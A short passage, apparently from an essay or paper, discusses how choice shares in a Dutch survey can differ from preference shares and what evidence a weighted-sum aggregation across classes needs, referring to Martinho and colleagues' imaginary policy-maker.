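The first row is more complicated than it looks, because the share of choices that favour an option can differ from the share of people who prefer it. An option that most people prefer can receive fewer choices than its rival if those people choose less consistently than the minority. In the Dutch survey, policy 7 lost to the status quo in this way.

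That survey recorded 16 choices per person and included the status quo, so it supplied most of the evidence the table lists. The main exception is evidence of how the classes' units compare, which the weighted sum requires, so Martinho and colleagues' imaginary policy-maker assumes that all three classes use the same units.
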